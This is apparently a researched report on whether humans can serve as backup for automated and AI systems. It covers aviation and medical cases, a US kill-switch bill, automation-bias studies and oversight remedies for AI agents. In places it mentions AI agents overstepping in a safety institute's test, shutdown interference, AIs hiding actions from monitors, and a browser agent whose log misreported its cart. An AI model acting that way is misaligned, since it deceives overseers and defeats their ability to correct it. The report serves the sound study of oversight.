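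The claim that a person adds nothing by following an adviser comes from an invented example, not a measurement. Companies that already use AI to monitor agents could measure the real effect fairly easily. They could occasionally show reviewers a recommendation to disable an agent the company knows is harmless, and sometimes withhold a warning about one it knows has misbehaved. If reviewers accepted nearly every false recommendation and missed nearly every misbehaving agent when the warning was withheld, the adviser would in effect be making the decisions. The company would also learn its adviser's false alarm rate, which reviewers need anyway.

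### Who could order a shutdown in the United States

A company can normally switch off its own agents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers who else could force it to. Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days before the agents in AISI's test began to overstep. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

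The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system they offer to others, if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. An emergency order would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.
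2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model and its records, tells users and confirms that it has complied.
4. The Secretary verifies this, for example by inspecting the company's premises.
5. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order.

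The party that can order a shutdown would therefore not be the one that can carry it out, and the bill relies on fines to enforce the orders. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, the fines would reach the minimum qualifying revenue of $500 million in 25 days. But a company can only switch off a model on servers it controls, so no fine could make it shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

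Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a shutdown, an AI hiding its actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These count only if they happen outside "structured testing". The incident at AISI happened in a test, so it would probably not qualify, even though it affected real people. The police tip is harder to classify because it is unclear whether having a model invent tasks for random web pages is structured testing.

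The power is also slower and narrower than the bill's name implies. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes it as covering AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text lets the Secretary use it only after an incident has occurred. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas AISI ended its runs within an hour. In a fast failure, the company or its software would still make the first decision, and the Secretary would act as backup if the company could not or would not act.

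That seems a reasonable role for a government, which can take days to decide and has the power to demand documents and testimony. But the Secretary will not have watched the agent, and would probably have to rely on the company's account, which may be based on what its AI monitors reported. The bill doesn't specify what evidence the Secretary needs, or require anyone to check an AI's finding against independent evidence. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress, but nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never learn that a shutdown was based on an AI's recommendation.

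## What the cases share and where they differ

This table compares the nine cases. Some entries are judgement calls, especially in the column on how unforeseen each failure was.

| Case | Unforeseen? | Evidence independent of the machine | Time to act | Recent practice | Power to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly: Boeing foresaw the fault but not how it would look | The other pilot's instruments | Seconds, by Boeing's assumption | None with this failure | Yes, but less with every delay | One flight saved, two lost, 346 dead |
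| Air France 447 | Partly: a known fault with a procedure | Nose angle and thrust | About a minute before the stall | At low altitude, and expected | Yes | 228 dead |
| Qantas 72 and 32 | Mostly | Steady instruments; a tail camera | 50 minutes or more | Ordinary flying | Yes, apart from a few seconds | All survived, at least 119 hurt |
| Polish endoscopists | No: the AI was off on set days | The camera image | Enough | Nearly half of colonoscopies | Yes | Unaided detection fell 6 points, cause disputed |
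| Patriot batteries | Partly: the general danger was known | Almost none | About a minute or less | Fast reactions, few false alarms | Yes | Three dead |
| Self-driving cars | Partly: known hazards, unknown weak points | Driver: the road. Helper: what the car sends | Driver: 2 to 4 seconds. Helper: seconds, or minutes in the power cut | Driver: one takeover that evening. Helper: constant | Driver: yes. Helper: mostly advice | One dead; nearly 1,600 long stoppages |
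| Diagnostic AI | Hidden from the participants | The heart sound | No emergency | Half judged unaided first | Yes | 58% right once the AI was always wrong |
| Claude Code | No: clearly dangerous commands | The text of the command | As long as they liked | Many approvals, few of them dangerous | Yes | 14% of dangerous commands blocked |
| Shutting down agents | Disputed | Network traffic; a student's own test | Three days unnoticed, then an hour | Unknown | AISI: yes. Student: no | Attack refused, all runs ended |

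Novelty alone doesn't explain why people fail. The two Qantas flights had the failures that designers had foreseen least, yet they ended best, while the Claude Code testers approved commands that anyone could have listed as dangerous beforehand. In most of the other cases, somebody had foreseen the fault but not how it would appear to the person, for example as a stall warning and a diving nose at the same moment.

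The power to act is the condition that a law can most easily require, but it explains very little of the difference between good and bad outcomes, because nearly everyone in the table had it.

Time and independent evidence explain more. The Qantas crews had both, while the Patriot crews had almost neither. But the physicians judging heart sounds and the people approving commands also had both, and they still missed a great deal because they had no reason to look. When an autopilot disconnects, an alarm sounds, so the crew has to work out what happened. The physicians first had to notice that something had happened. Extra time helps a crew that is already searching for the cause much more than it helps someone who thinks nothing is wrong.

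Across the cases, recent practice has the weakest link to whether human backup worked. The Air France copilots had rehearsed the fault they faced, but under different conditions, and the Polish doctors apparently got worse even though they kept practising.

Nine cases can't establish any of these patterns, and pooled experiments are a better test. The cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous or well documented. Their outcomes are also hard to compare, since some are counted in deaths and others in percentage points. With so few cases and so many features to compare, a reader could find several other patterns.

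### Does more automation make failures worse?

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. The best-known one on this question, from 2014, pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation when it takes over more of the task, for example by choosing an action as well as displaying information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the result the lumberjack effect, because higher trees fall harder, and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had published the meta-analysis with another colleague.

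Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. While the automation worked, the average score was 0.51. In the nine experiments that tested what happened when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the score was −0.34. People also tended to know less about what was going on when the automation did more. These scores measure how consistently performance changed, so a designer can't use them to judge whether the loss would be trivial or disastrous.

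The pattern was much stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments where one system only helped people understand the situation and the other also chose or carried out the action. Those figures come from at most six experiments. If they hold up, a machine can safely do much of the analysis as long as people keep choosing what to do. That is hard to arrange when people have as little time as the Patriot crews had.

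Most of the participants were students working on simplified tasks, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the result carries over to experts. They had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so nobody can deduce from a laboratory game how people will perform in a power plant. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested this with licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear simulator with varying degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

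Wickens and colleagues replied that the wrong thing had failed. The automation in the simulator was a computerised system that guided crews through their procedures, and it worked throughout. What failed was a valve in the plant. They also objected that:

- the study had no measure of performance when everything worked, so it could not show a trade-off;
- the awareness test asked which readings mattered, and did not ask what the readings were;
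- eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference;
- the operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

The objection about the valve seems close to decisive. An aid that keeps working can easily help people deal with a fault somewhere else, as the fault display did on Qantas 32, but this is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself is wrong. Still, the reply doesn't show that results from students apply to reactor operators. Wickens and colleagues concede that their analysis had few data from real operators in complex settings, and they consider it an open question whether the effect holds there. The dispute has continued since, and no experiment has settled it.

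The accident cases fit the lumberjack effect, though they would, since a crash is how most of them came to anyone's attention.

### Worse together than the better one alone

Other research compares how well people and AI do together and apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before generative AI became common. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

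Who was better alone mattered a great deal. If it was the person, the combination beat both by 0.46, and if it was the AI, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments ran the same set-up on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the machine if they are good at the task themselves, but not if they are bad at it. This hypothesis is very close to Bainbridge's old complaint about asking operators to check a computer that decides better than they do. It also implies that people will add less to ordinary decisions as AI improves, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

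The 2024 result is now mostly of historical interest because the systems have changed. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's successor study, covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and the agents had included 420 papers by late October. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. That shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The estimate is also based on just 54 experiments, since most researchers never test the AI by itself.

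Automating the review adds another risk. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI from another company also checked samples, and agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. These rates are decent, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Both findings are exploratory. Who leads may also matter. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams, but not human-only teams, at assessing whether social science research could be reproduced.

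None of these experiments tests human backup directly, because they average over ordinary cases and the AI usually works. They measure the harm from involving a person, but the benefit comes on the rare occasions when the AI breaks. The hotel reviews allow a rough estimate of how often the AI would have to break for the person to be worth having. When the AI works, involving the person lowers accuracy by 4 points. Suppose that when the AI broke, it got everything wrong, and the person always noticed and judged alone, with 55 per cent accuracy. The person would then be worth having if the AI was broken in more than 4 cases out of 59, or about one in 15. This assumes that all errors count equally and that the person always notices, which nobody in the table managed.

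### People also reject good advice

In the pooled results, people working with an AI that is better than they are at the task perform worse than the AI alone. If they simply did what it recommended, as one popular account holds, they would perform exactly as well as it does. They must therefore also be overruling it when it is right, as the intensive care doctors did when they stopped 29 per cent of safe recommendations.

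In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people can underrate an AI and still lean on it. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident about what they knew themselves, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers shows that deference can also depend on the direction of the mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each teacher a piece of schoolwork already wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Half the teachers got work that deserved an 8 and the rest got work that deserved a 2, which they could work out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI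 had.

| The mark of 5 was | Average error left, colleague's mark | Average error left, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers let more of a harsh mark stand if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22 per cent after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14 per cent. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that people defer more to an AI than to a colleague when the mark is harsh, not that they interfere too much with an AI.

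The researchers' explanation is that harshness makes an AI seem competent. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they asked teachers what they thought of the grader after the marking, and in both situations teachers on average rated the AI's ability below a colleague's.

The results in the column for colleagues may be more important. Those teachers were also well over a point off on average, even though the correct answers were listed in front of them. Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. This supports the suspicion that a physician misled by a faulty AI would often have followed a mistaken colleague too, although the experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion.

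How much people defer to AI also depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that had found automation bias with four that had not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the nine had paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in, and the few that tested experts on familiar tasks found much weaker bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes the bias as varying with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. But even physicians trained to evaluate AI critically did markedly worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

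### Remedies, and the condition each one repairs

If a rescue needs several conditions at once, a remedy for only one of them has a limited effect. In the earlier invented example, each of four conditions held 70 per cent of the time and the person caught 24 per cent of failures. A perfect remedy for one condition would raise that to 34 per cent. Improving all four halfway to perfect, to 85 per cent each, would raise it to 52 per cent. That may be why trials of a single remedy so often disappoint, and it supports the advice of Mitchell and colleagues to combine several. Their paper lists remedies for people who oversee AI agents but tests none of them. Other researchers have tested some.

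| Remedy | Condition it repairs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided practice | Skill | Proposed; indirect evidence is mixed |
| Rehearsed surprises | Understanding | Tested in simulators, with some success |
| Independent information | Noticing, understanding | Tested, with mixed results |
| Fewer and larger decisions | Noticing | Seen in use, but not in a controlled comparison |
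| Automatic safe states | Time | In use; tested for braking in cars |
| A second automated check | Noticing | Tested on known dangers, with good results |

Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between aided and unaided work. Such practice plausibly helps, given the pilots who had kept their hand-flying skills. But neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study assigned some doctors to extra practice and others to none, so neither can show how much practice helps.

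Rehearsing surprises has better support. In the simulator study, unpredictable training helped pilots in unexpected situations, although all of those situations had a known right response.

**Independent information.** Giving people information that the failure hasn't affected is much harder than giving them more information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that operates a web browser and logs each step for the user. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised the agent on everyday errands. Person and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of 12 attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In another task, one participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items added to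 the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

The researchers then tried other displays on 12 more people. A flowchart of the agent's process worked worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably, and a tidy picture of the process encouraged that reasoning. A summary of what the task required worked best, so the final design stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions.

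In the last study, again with 12 people, participants found errors considerably faster with the new design (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations). Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily go undetected, and the time saved has some value. But for human backup, finding errors faster doesn't make up for false confidence, because people who are confident that the agent is right stop looking for errors.

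Other attempts have similar limits:

- Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled single components. The benefit did not appear when the automation carried out whole procedures, which is much closer to what an AI agent does.
- In *Confirmation bias* (2026), people checked answers from a system that they knew was right most of the time. Searching the web made them more confident in its answers even when these were wrong, and none of the simple checking routines gave an overall advantage.
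- *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that 93 per cent of participants who had received a warning later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82 per cent of the others. Noticing any mistake in a whole session is a low bar, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

The most encouraging result is the traffic light that helped physicians, which used other models' judgements of the case. Similarly, the useful evidence in the accident cases came from a second instrument or from looking out of a window. A clearer account from the system under suspicion does not provide this kind of outside evidence.

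**Fewer and larger decisions.** Claude Code's users evidently read plans more carefully than commands, but nobody randomly assigned them to one or the other, and a plan is also easier to have an opinion about. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all of it for review. The aquarium passes suggest a risk in this, because a reviewer can miss a small wrong assumption inside a large, sensible-looking result. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes sorting actions by risk instead. Low-risk actions would go ahead, a person would confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. This is also only a proposal, and it depends on somebody sorting the actions correctly.

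**Safe states.** A system that can put itself into a safe state gives the person time to think. Volvo's emergency braking did this well in simulations of the Tempe crash. Kasneci and Kasneci want agents to stop by default when it is unclear whose instructions they are following. Stopping doesn't work where no safe stop exists, as in an aircraft, and it can fail when too many systems stop together, as it did for San Francisco's fire crews.

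*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes giving an agent more scope only where there is evidence that it can detect failures and recover from them safely, and warns against treating a takeover button as proof of control. Boeing did roughly the opposite when it gave MCAS more authority over the stabiliser, assuming that pilots would recover from a failure.

A second automated check is the remedy with the strongest numerical evidence, which comes from Anthropic's check for Claude Code and covers only familiar dangers. It also spares people the task they do worst, which is searching hundreds of harmless items for a harmful one.

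Mitchell and colleagues suggest another way to make that work less hopeless, which is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer sees 200 a day, they will see a real one about once a week. Planting one in every 100 would add two a day, enough to keep the reviewer looking and to measure how many errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

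None of the six remedies in the table deals with the power to act. Most of the people in the nine cases formally had that power, but people can still lose something by using it. Mitchell and colleagues propose dropping productivity targets that punish careful review, and choosing overseers who don't benefit when the AI's work goes through. A programmer on a deadline whose agent asks for permission is both the overseer and the person who benefits.
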